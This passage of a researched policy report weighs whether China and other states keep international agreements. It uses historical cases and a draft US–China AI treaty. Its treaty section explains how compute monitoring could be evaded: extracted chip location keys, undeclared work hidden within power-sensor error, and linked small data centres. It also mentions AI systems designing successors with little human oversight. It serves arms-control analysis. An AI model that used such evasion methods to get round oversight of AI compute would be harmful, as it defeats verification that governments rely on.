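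Even then the Soviet government kept lying. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers showing that officials debated and continued the cover-up, and misled President Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. Alibek once delivered a false official reply to a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but the Russian military never opened its biological institutes, and under Vladimir Putin Russia went back to denying everything.

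Zilinskas lists six reasons for the Soviet decision to pursue biological weapons, including that the programme would probably stay secret. The Soviet Union could prepare diseases its enemies had no defence against, and the United States had just ended its own programme. Moscow faced no penalty for about 18 years. After Pasechnik's defection, Washington and London protested quietly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev.

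It is less clear what the Soviet state gained. Historians still don't know how the armed forces meant to use the weapons, and according to the University of Maryland presentation, the military had no long-range missile to carry them. The scientists gained a great deal. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who championed the programme, supposedly said that nobody would pay for medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

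Distrust of the United States also played a part. The KGB told scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons, and in the late 1960s the US government had spread false hints that it had a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians who call this deception "a horrendous mistake". The deception may not have mattered much, since none of the available Politburo papers mentions it.

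One episode suggests that inspections would have made a difference. By November 1986 the Politburo expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites, so it set a timetable for destroying its germ stockpiles and the machines that filled the bombs. The armed forces delayed the destruction. Advanced research, which is much easier to hide, continued.

### China's pledge on commercial hacking

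In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Nine months later, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

The best public data came from the American security company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China or working in China's interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly counts of more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. So the decline began over a year before the pledge, though it steepened around the time of the summit. The last figure may be too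 low, because victims often take months to discover an intrusion.

FireEye attributed the decline to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure and American pressure. The timing fits American pressure fairly well. The United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, just before the decline, and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. But 13 of the 72 groups were still breaking into companies after the pledge, and FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72.

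The improvement lasted perhaps two years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, in a campaign that ran into 2018. China called the charges fabricated and said it opposed commercial hacking. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose from new sanctions.

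Cheating on this pledge leaves traces on the victims' networks, but to prove it, investigators also have to establish who did it and why. Stolen navigation software, for example, could help either a Chinese company or China's navy, and only theft for the company would break the pledge.

### Hong Kong

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the 1997 handover, with its own executive, legislature and independent courts. What happened there was visible without investigators. The UK government still measures events against those terms in its *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong*.

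China mostly left Hong Kong's system in place for the first two decades. After huge protests in 2019, it imposed a national security law with penalties of up to life imprisonment. In 2021 it cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from half to 20 out of 90 and introduced political vetting of candidates. Britain has considered China in continuing breach since then. However, Britain still sees a high degree of autonomy in economic and financial affairs, which earn Beijing money, according to *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*, a summary by the campaign group Hong Kong Watch.

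China denies breaching the Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. In March 2026, the Chinese Embassy in the UK said the declaration was essentially about China resuming sovereignty and gave Britain no right to interfere (*Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong*, 2026). Chinese officials in Hong Kong have argued that Britain's role ended in 1997, according to the South China Morning Post. That argument is hard to reconcile with a promise about the following 50 years. But the declaration named no court or arbitrator to settle disputes, and Britain could not impose serious consequences on China for breaking it.

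### Nuclear exports and testing

China reportedly gave Pakistan a nuclear bomb design in the early 1980s, before China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When China joined in 1992, it promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. But in the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for uranium centrifuges, for a laboratory closed to international inspectors.

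American intelligence discovered the sale, and it became public in 1996. Chinese officials said their leaders hadn't known about it. Washington found no proof that they had, and waived sanctions after China promised not to help any more uninspected facilities. China's later record is better, though it has built reactors in Pakistan despite the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it joined in 2004. China says an earlier contract covered the reactors.

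China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and preparing larger tests (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). He also accused China of "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock (NPR, *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*, 2026). China denied the accusations.

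The public evidence for the alleged Chinese nuclear test is thin. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the American case includes a tiny tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. The organisation that monitors the test ban says the station picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, according to Aaj TV's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. The organisation's network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were well below that.

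CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against the allegation. Eleven days after the accusation, no other government had confirmed it, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) from PISM, a Polish research institute. On-site inspections might settle the matter, but the test ban treaty provides for them only once it is in force, which cannot happen until both China and the United States ratify it.

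### The banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising for about five years when they should have been falling. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the gas in air blown from the mainland to stations in South Korea and Japan. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, published by Dialogue Earth, explains their method.

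China responded with inspections. The German science news service idw reports that the authorities described arrests, seizures and the demolition of production sites, but said they had found only small amounts of banned substances, far less than the air measurements implied. Even so, global CFC-11 emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, according to Science News. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) estimates that new production left up to 112,000 extra tonnes in the region, mostly in foam that will leak for years.

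There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered the violation. The factories were probably trying to save money, and local officials probably failed to stop them. Once foreigners could prove the violation, the government had little reason to damage its reputation to protect a few foam makers. An AI agreement could fail similarly if companies hid their work from Beijing, though a frontier laboratory is harder to overlook than a small chemical plant.

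### How democracies leave agreements

Democracies also abandon agreements, usually in public. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Russia objected but could not accuse the United States of cheating.

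The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal was closer to breaking a promise. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was staying within the limits, but Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, and had no clause allowing this. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, announcing each step.

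Secret cheating is worse for the other side than open withdrawal because it gives the violator a head start, which is the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. After an open withdrawal, both countries usually return to the race at about the same time. But notice helps only a country that can still catch up. If China had closed its frontier laboratories and the United States then left an AI treaty, six months' notice might not be enough for China to rebuild them.

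Democracies have also secretly broken agreements. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having chemical weapons, tanks or an air force. In the 1920s the Weimar Republic, a democracy, secretly trained soldiers and pilots in the Soviet Union, and Zilinskas mentions joint exercises there with chemical weapons. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the arrangement in December 1926, a member of the German parliament denounced it, and the government fell, but the training continued until 1933.

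### Does regime type predict reliability?

There are good arguments both for and against the view that democracies keep agreements better than authoritarian states do. Voters, courts and journalists can punish a democratic leader who breaks a promise, and political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*. But voters can also replace that leader with someone who never liked the promise. Most of the statistical research is about wars, alliances and diplomacy, because nobody has a complete list of secret treaty violations.

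Brett Ashley Leeds (1999) compared pairs of states from 1953 to 1978 and found more cooperation between two democracies than between a democracy and an autocracy. In a 2003 study of alliances from 1816 to 1944, she also found democracies less likely to abandon their allies in war. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch instead found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. They argued that changing majorities make it harder for a democracy to stick to a policy. The results depend partly on which alliances researchers count and whether they check exactly what each ally had promised.

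Later research distinguishes between kinds of autocracy. Jessica Weeks (2008) studied military threats from 1946 to 1999. If autocrats could back down without being punished at home, other states should have resisted their threats more often than those of democracies. She found that other states did resist personal dictatorships more often, but they resisted single-party states about as often as they resisted democracies. Her explanation is that senior party figures can punish a leader much as voters can. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) used data on diplomatic events from the 1990s and early 2000s and found that single-party governments cooperated more than other autocracies.

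China is a single-party state, so this research is mildly encouraging. It is less encouraging than it would have been a decade ago, because Xi has abolished presidential term limits and purged senior officials, leaving fewer people who could punish him. The studies also measure threats and cooperation, which are only loosely related to whether a state keeps a burdensome arms treaty.

Trade ties may also matter. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation*, found that autocracies at the centre of networks of trade agreements start fewer militarised disputes. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) studied about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their interests diverged from those of other members, and that nationalist governments did not explain most withdrawals.

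### Why high compliance can mislead

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments keep most of their treaties, but that many treaties require little of them. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

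Suppose 100 states sign a ban on a weapon that only ten of them ever wanted, and five of those ten build it in secret. The compliance rate is 95 per cent overall, but only 50 per cent among the states that had to give something up. Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention may look similar.

In a 2005 study, Jana von Stein examined an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Earlier research had found that countries that accepted the rule were much more likely to follow it. When she accounted for the conditions that led countries to accept the rule, most of the apparent effect of accepting it disappeared.

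States choose which agreements to join, which also distorts comparisons between regimes. The United States needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so it often stays out of agreements it might have broken. An autocrat can ratify almost anything. China's record on nuclear exports improved after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty may have restrained it, or China may have joined once it had less interest in spreading nuclear weapons.

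### Secrecy and interest

The same Soviet government kept one treaty while cheating on another, which differences between political systems can't explain. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, it destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, while American inspectors watched. At the time, it was still hiding its banned germ weapons. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and the radar never went into operation.

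Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile after that, and left the treaty over it in 2019. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the rules. The end of inspections made cheating easier, but it was probably not the only cause of any violation. Russia's interests had also changed by then, because neighbours such as China were free to build missiles that Russia had given up.

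Detecting a violation doesn't always stop it. Everyone could see what China was doing in Hong Kong, but China cared much more about control there than about British protests. It cared far less about the foam makers, and exposure worked in that case. The states' records in these cases fit their interests and the chance of being caught and punished better than they fit regime type. But the sample is small and uneven, and it would not include violations that stayed secret.

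Regime type still matters because it affects how long a secret lasts. Weimar Germany had a free press and an opposition in parliament, and its secret came out within a few years. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden until one of them defected. A democracy that signs a deep AI agreement with China should therefore expect violations to take longer to detect than they would in another democracy. China faces the risk that the next American election could bring in a government that abandons the agreement.

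## Could violations of an AI agreement be detected and punished?

AI is easier to police than germ weapons in one respect. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme in ordinary-looking research institutes, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips that few factories can make and that use a lot of electricity.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty built around this fact. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign it. But the draft sets out limits and procedures, so we can examine how a government would cheat and who would notice.

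### What the draft would limit

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times that many. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and could start only after both American and Chinese inspectors had approved the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody can recall the open-weight models already in circulation, so the draft would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

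Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners could keep using their chips to run existing AI systems.

Governments would also restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips, because progress in any of these would let a developer do more with fewer or less visible chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

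An Executive Council would oversee a technical body of inspectors and engineers. The council's founding members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. This rule reflects the two countries' lead in AI, but it would let either one block action when it is the suspect.

### Following the chips

Inspectors would begin at the factories that make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each new chip, follow it to a declared data centre, and use cameras and seals to check that it stayed there. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Chinese factories that make AI chips would need the same inspections as TSMC's.

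Chips that companies bought before the agreement are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and Nvidia's sales records won't show where those ended up. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 98 per cent of them, the other 20,000 could do 10^24 operations in 14 hours at the speed the draft assumes.

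Chips might eventually report their own location. A server at a known address would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the key could copy it to another device near the server and take the chip elsewhere. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe protecting this key as the main security problem.

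### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who had counted a data centre's chips would still need to check whether they were running models for customers or training a forbidden one. They could do this by re-running part of the work. The data centre would keep a record of every job, including the code, the data and snapshots of the model at regular intervals. An inspector would choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculation from the snapshot at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. If the records for 1 per cent of the intervals were false, re-running 300 intervals would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, even if there were millions in total.

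Inspectors would also have to show that the declared jobs accounted for all the chips' time. Otherwise an operator could submit accurate records for most of its chips and leave out the rest. Power meters and other sensors could help estimate how much work the chips had done, but in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, an error of 5 per cent could hide the work of 500 chips, which could reach the cap in about 23 days.

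Re-running work also takes computers that both governments trust not to leak their code and data. Scher and Thiergart doubt these would be easy to arrange.

A cruder method, which would need no access to code, would be to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The centre could still run a chatbot, but it couldn't efficiently train a large model.

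*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could each verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors combined with re-runs of the chips' computations. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Governments could use these now, but results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how well they kept quiet. A determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers solved several open problems, and much of the equipment did not exist in 2025.

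The table gives estimates from 2024 and 2025 of how soon each method could be ready.

| Method | When it could start |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras and seals | Immediately, if governments allow access |
| Satellite images and power data | Immediately, for large sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Immediately, with uncertain results |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | After minor changes to existing technology |
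| Secure devices added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, plus installation |
| New chips with strong built-in security | Two to five years to develop, plus manufacturing |
| Re-running declared work | After more research, and once both sides have computers they trust |

The estimate of two to five years dates from 2024, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress over the following year. In the meantime, the draft requires owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing.

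### Could a country hide a data centre?

An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. Large clusters therefore need substations and transmission lines, and give off heat that satellites can detect. The next table shows how much electricity the chips alone would use, how long they would take to reach the draft's cap, and how Scher and colleagues rate the chance of finding them.

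| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

The cap is deliberately low, and a state that wanted a decisive advantage would have to go far beyond it, so these times are less alarming than they look. The earlier estimate for GPT-5, which assumed slower chips, implies that 10,000 H100s would need about six months to match that model's training computation, and 1,000 would need about five years. For now, a hidden site small enough to escape notice would be too slow to pose a threat.

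A violator could try to avoid detection by linking many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that centres with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so they would rather track chips than search for suspicious buildings. Such a search would also produce false alarms, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power. The draft suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none is a disguised data centre.

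### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed cap of 10^24 operations would allow more capable models every year, and governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to stop capability from rising.

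| Years after the agreement | What 10^24 operations can achieve, in today's operations | Cap needed to hold capability constant | Largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 H100s |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | Less than one H100 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | A fifteenth of an H100 |

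After a little over four years, a developer could legally match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. By the fifth year, governments would have to monitor good gaming computers. Hidden sites would also become more useful. After two years of such progress, the thousand chips that now need five years to match GPT-5's training would need about seven months.

The threefold rate comes from a period in which companies spent heavily on improving their methods and could test them in large training runs. A ban on that research would presumably slow progress. At 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold improvement would take 11 years, and at 1.2-fold, 25 years. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone provided a roughly sevenfold saving, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

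Yet the research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a new method, and satellites would not detect their work. The Soviet Union likewise continued its germ-weapons research while planning to destroy the stockpiles that inspectors might find.

The technical body could lower the cap at once if delay seemed dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Either government could block a lower cap, and the agreement would then loosen without anyone violating it.

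A limit on training is also weaker if existing models can do AI research. A country could then use its permitted chips to run thousands of these models as researchers looking for better methods. Scher and colleagues thought the systems of August 2025 were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. They expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer AI advanced before an agreement.

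### Are closed societies harder to inspect?

Satellites can photograph a data centre in Xinjiang as easily as one in Texas, but other information is harder to get about China. Journalists, planning records and company accounts reveal a lot about American data centres. An American engineer can also take a complaint to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project might go to prison.

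The draft would ban retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum, but they could accept it only if the government they had exposed let them leave. The draft would also let a researcher's own government oversee interviews with foreign inspectors, officially to prevent misconduct, and few people would confess to a secret programme under those conditions.

AI projects depend on a small group of specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff worldwide, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Foreign intelligence agencies could track many of them and would notice if several well-known researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs around the same time. But a police state could watch the same people to make sure they didn't reveal a violation.

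China would have its own reasons to distrust the United States. The draft agreement allows less physical access to military and intelligence data centres than to others, and relies more on automated checks there. Both governments would probably insist on this, as neither may want the other's inspectors inside, but these data centres are also the best places to hide a secret project.

Inspections of companies raise a similar problem. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, so an American developer that reported a training run would have to worry that its secrets would reach Beijing. The damage might be limited, since developers would be allowed to use only approved methods for runs above 10^22 operations, but training data can be sensitive too. Baker and colleagues hope technology could let inspectors check claims without seeing the underlying code or data.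 If that worked, a government that feared inspections, as Saddam Hussein's did, would have less reason to obstruct them.

An authoritarian government might comply faster in one respect. Beijing could probably order companies to move their chips within 120 days. American owners might go to court and demand compensation under the Constitution, so the United States could miss the deadline without trying to cheat.

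### Who would punish a violation?

Under the draft, a country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would have to be let in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. These measures would make it hard to remove 10,000 chips, but a day is plenty of time to erase data.

The draft's weak point is that the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus before the 24 hours begin. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could veto one of an American site. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the draft's models, a suspected country can't block an inspection alone, because the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Even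 so, no country asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The same veto would protect a country that inspectors had caught violating the agreement. The council could call for sanctions or make the violator give up its chips, but only if the violator agreed. An appeal to the UN Security Council would face the same problem, because China and the United States have vetoes there too.

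That leaves each government to impose its own penalties. Cutting off chips would work well against most countries, because few can make their own. It would work slowly against China, which could keep using the chips it had, probably for several years, while its own factories made more. The United States already restricts sales of the best chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. China couldn't cut off America's chip supply in return, though it could restrict exports of rare earths and other materials.

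Ordinary sanctions are slow and don't always work. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite years of sanctions. Sanctions could come too late against a violator that could quickly develop a prohibited AI capability.

Chip controls could act much faster if chips needed regular permission to keep running. As an option outside the main draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US and China might both have to renew each chip's licence, or that each might hold a switch that could disable the other's clusters. This would make cheating very risky, but it would also let either government shut down much of the other's AI industry during a crisis over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues advise caution about devices that both verify and enforce, and suggest that any enforcement should need approval from several parties.

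A government might also leave the agreement openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, twice what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required. Before leaving, the country would have to disable its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or hand them over. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do either.

As a last resort, the draft would let any member use force if there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after an air strike on its territory.

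### Would threatened sabotage work better?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state approaching superintelligence would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, and that fear of sabotage could stop states from trying. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers are each deterred because the other could still strike back after an attack.

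A rival might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. None of this would require a treaty, and the threat of such attacks might even persuade a government to admit inspectors.

David Abecassis, who later helped write the draft treaty, doubts that this would be stable. A deterrent threat needs a clear line that the other side can tell it is crossing. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, a stage he thinks would last for months and be visible to rivals. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis objects that this stage might pass too quickly for anyone to respond. AI may also take over research gradually, with no single step large enough to justify an attack. And if a threat is meant to win access for inspectors, the government making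 it must be able to tell, before any inspectors arrive, when to carry it out.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined government. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An AI developer could restore its model from a saved copy after an attack. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, sabotage slowed both countries but never halted them. A state that expected to dominate the world might accept a delay, so its rival would have to threaten something worse, which would carry a greater risk of war.

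His solution is to set the limit earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, and the draft treaty does roughly this. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips would be a violation regardless of its use, and inspectors could confirm it by visiting the site.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, everyone can usually tell who fired, and retaliation would almost certainly succeed. None of this clearly holds for AI. Engineers can rebuild a sabotaged data centre or move a training run elsewhere, and a government might not recognise a rival's decisive advance until it was too late.

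Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the victim could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could even reject MAIM by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation. They call that risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

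Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer these critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect security officials to understand the stakes. If a country's AI systems were designing their own successors with little human oversight, they argue, even its allies would be alarmed, because they would suffer too if nobody could control the result. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that states could agree to keep their AI computing in a few places and make it more transparent, so that it stayed vulnerable. But MAIM would then need an agreement and inspectors to verify it.

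*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to attack before a rival gains the advantage in AI. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is much less likely than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. According to the newsletter Import AI's description of their findings, the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe that AI will be extremely powerful. A government that takes warnings about superintelligence seriously therefore has more reason to sign a treaty, but also more reason to attack if it thinks the other side is cheating.

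Other RAND papers propose ways to make countries safer without threatening an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should strengthen its AI systems and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

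Better defences could help an agreement too. If a secret project were less likely to disable a rival's armed forces, cheating would be less tempting, and the agreement could survive even if violations took longer to detect. But the same defences might make a government less afraid of a race, and so less willing to sign.

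## How do authoritarian governments use AI against their populations today?

The case for racing also depends on the claim that an authoritarian government would use powerful AI against its own people. Several governments already use weaker AI for *digital repression*, which means using digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate or punish people for political ends. But much of what people call AI repression consists of ordinary databases, simple rules and many officials.

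The evidence varies in quality. Leaked police files can show what officials did. Procurement notices show what a government wanted to buy, but not whether it worked. Victims can describe what happened to them but usually can't tell which software flagged them, and companies that sell surveillance systems have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Identifying people

Most estimates put the number of surveillance cameras in China in the hundreds of millions, though nobody outside its government knows the actual figure. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), traces the present system to advances in computer vision in the 2010s, when software became able to recognise faces reliably and to search far more footage than people could watch. This kind of AI was in wide use years before ChatGPT.

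In late 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Police later went to some protesters' homes to warn them, even though these protesters had covered their faces and never dealt with officers before. The visits don't prove that police used facial recognition to identify them, because police also track phones.

One of the best-documented cases in Russia comes from a court judgment. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of him online and detained him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. No Russian document mentioned facial recognition, but the judges concluded that the police had used it, because they could hardly have found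 him so fast without it and the government didn't deny it. (The ruling did little for Russians, since their country had already left the court's jurisdiction.)

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in 2023 that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Police also used the Moscow metro's system, Sfera, to stop known activists before they reached a protest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Sfera with a Chinese system and with others used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel. It finds some of the same weaknesses under democratic and authoritarian governments, including gaps in regulation and staff who ignore the rules on human oversight.

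Iran uses cameras to enforce its dress code for women. In April 2023 the police announced that cameras would identify women without headscarves, and drivers began receiving threats by text message that their cars would be impounded. Officials have talked about facial recognition, but police can find a car's owner from its number plate with technology that is decades old. The system also relies on informers. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a car carrying an unveiled woman. They also described surveillance drones in Tehran and facial recognition at the gate of one university.

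When protests spread across Iran in January 2026, the government cut off almost all internet access and its forces fired on the crowds. It acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. An internet blackout also interferes with a state's own online monitoring, so the government was willing to rely on armed force and give up some digital surveillance during its worst crisis in years.

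### How Xinjiang's police platform chose suspects

The Chinese system in the comparison by Sania and colleagues is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police used in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, during a campaign of mass detention that began around 2017. According to credible estimates, detention camps there held up to one million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. China called the camps vocational training centres and said they prevented terrorism.

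The most detailed public account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the app that officials used to communicate with IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and could not reach the central computers, so they could see what officials had to collect and investigate, but not exactly how the platform chose people for investigation.

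Officials used the app to record people's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, religion and political affiliation. The platform combined this with information from cameras, checkpoints, electricity records, parcel deliveries and "wifi sniffers" that log nearby phones and computers, and linked it to each person's identity card number. In a separate programme, the authorities collected DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

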